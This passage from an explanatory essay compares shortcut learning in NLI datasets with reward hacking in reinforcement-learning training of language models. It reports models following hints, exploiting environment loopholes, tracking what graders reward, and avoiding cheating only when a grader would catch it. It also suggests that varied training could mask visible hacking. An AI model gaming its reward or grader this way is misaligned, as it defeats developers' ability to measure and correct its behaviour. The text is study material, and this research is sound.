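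Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and the model earned a reward only for the correct answer. The researchers varied how often the hints were right during training, then measured how much the model's answers changed when they swapped one wrong hint for another. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

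The reward had no error here, because a program could check the arithmetic. The hints were an artifact of the training problems. An ordinary held-out test would have hidden the shortcut. With four options, a model that always followed hints that were right half the time would score 50%, twice what it would get by guessing. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* likewise finds that policies often learn to exploit loopholes in four kinds of deliberately flawed environment without being told to.

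Developers can also use the mathematics to anticipate such changes. Soubki and colleagues' estimates closely tracked the measured rise in hint-following. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which draws on 318 post-training runs, reports that developers can better predict how a behaviour will spread if they know both how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favours it. In its equation, the initial push towards a behaviour is proportional to how common it already is. If two behaviours earn the same average advantage, one found in half of the responses gets 50 times the push of one found in 1%. This suggests that a model may learn to exploit an artifact in ordinary responses sooner than a rare and bizarre loophole, although a large enough reward could offset the loophole's rarity.

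However, developers have to name a behaviour before they can track it this way, just as McCoy and colleagues had to suspect that models were relying on word overlap before they could write HANS.

Active optimization makes a reward model's flaws more dangerous than a benchmark's, but it can also make them easier to see, as with the surge in lists that Eisenstein and colleagues noticed. A useful record would list each exploit developers found, when it became common in training, and when somebody noticed it. If people usually noticed exploits before release, SNLI's three-year delay would be a poor guide to reward models. If exploits often lasted through several releases, the delay would be more relevant, and the harm could be greater.

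### Does more variety still help?

The usual advice in NLP was to make training data more varied, so that a narrow trick would stop working. Højmark and colleagues mention a game-playing agent that earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right. If the designers had put the coin in different places, running right would often have failed.

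The same advice might have a bad side effect in reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed total amount of compute, more varied training will favour strategies that work across many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards and doing that.

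Some arithmetic shows why this could happen. Suppose developers have 10,000 training steps. If they use them all on one environment, the model gets 10,000 steps to practice a trick that works only there. If they divide the steps evenly among 100 environments, the model gets 100 steps to practice each such trick, but it can still use all 10,000 to practice a strategy that works everywhere.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, gives more detailed conditions using a toy model of the same idea. In the model, a policy either reasons about the reward or does not, and it gets better at whichever approach it uses more. Practice in one environment also helps in similar ones. Reward-seeking wins out with enough environments if it gives an advantage on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as ordinary skills. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes.

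These conditions may not hold. In the toy model, getting better at a task without thinking about the reward does not help a policy that does think about it, an assumption the post calls unrealistic. In the comments, one reader points out that arithmetic also works across many environments but is not reward-seeking. Another suggests that a motive specific to one task might make the best strategies for that task easier to find.

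The objection about arithmetic matters because it implies that variety favours general strategies of every kind. In NLI, the hope was that comparing the two sentences would be the only rule general enough to survive. In reinforcement learning, doing the task well and scoring well with the grader may both survive, and the two strategies look the same wherever the grader is right.

NLI had a milder version of this problem. MultiNLI covered a variety of genres but still contained cues from the way people wrote the hypotheses. For reward models, this suggests varying the annotators and graders as well as the prompts. If the graders have different weaknesses, a fixed habit such as padding should then earn less reward. This variety might not discourage a policy that learns what each grader rewards, and could even increase such a policy's advantage.

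Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, explains why reward hacking and reward-seeking need separate measurements. Reward hacking means earning a high reward by doing something the designers did not intend. A policy can do this without reward-seeking, as when a boat in a racing game circles to collect points without any concept of reward. But a reward-seeking model might avoid cheating on a coding test because it expects a grader to catch it. More variety could therefore reduce visible hacking while increasing reward-seeking, and developers who counted only the hacks would see an improvement.

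The evidence from trained models is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that a late version of o3 followed its grader more than an early version did. But vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so the failed replication does not refute the original result, but it suggests that such training does not always produce reward-seeking. Comparing earlier and later versions of a model also cannot isolate the effect of variety.

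Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model with equal compute, some on a few environments and others on many, and then running Højmark and colleagues' test on every copy. If the copies with more varied training followed the grader more often, developers could not rely on variety as NLP researchers did. If they followed it no more often and also used fewer narrow tricks, the advice from NLP would still hold. *Physics of RL* proposes starting with small models in which researchers can control the advantage of reward-seeking, because real training runs change too many things at once.
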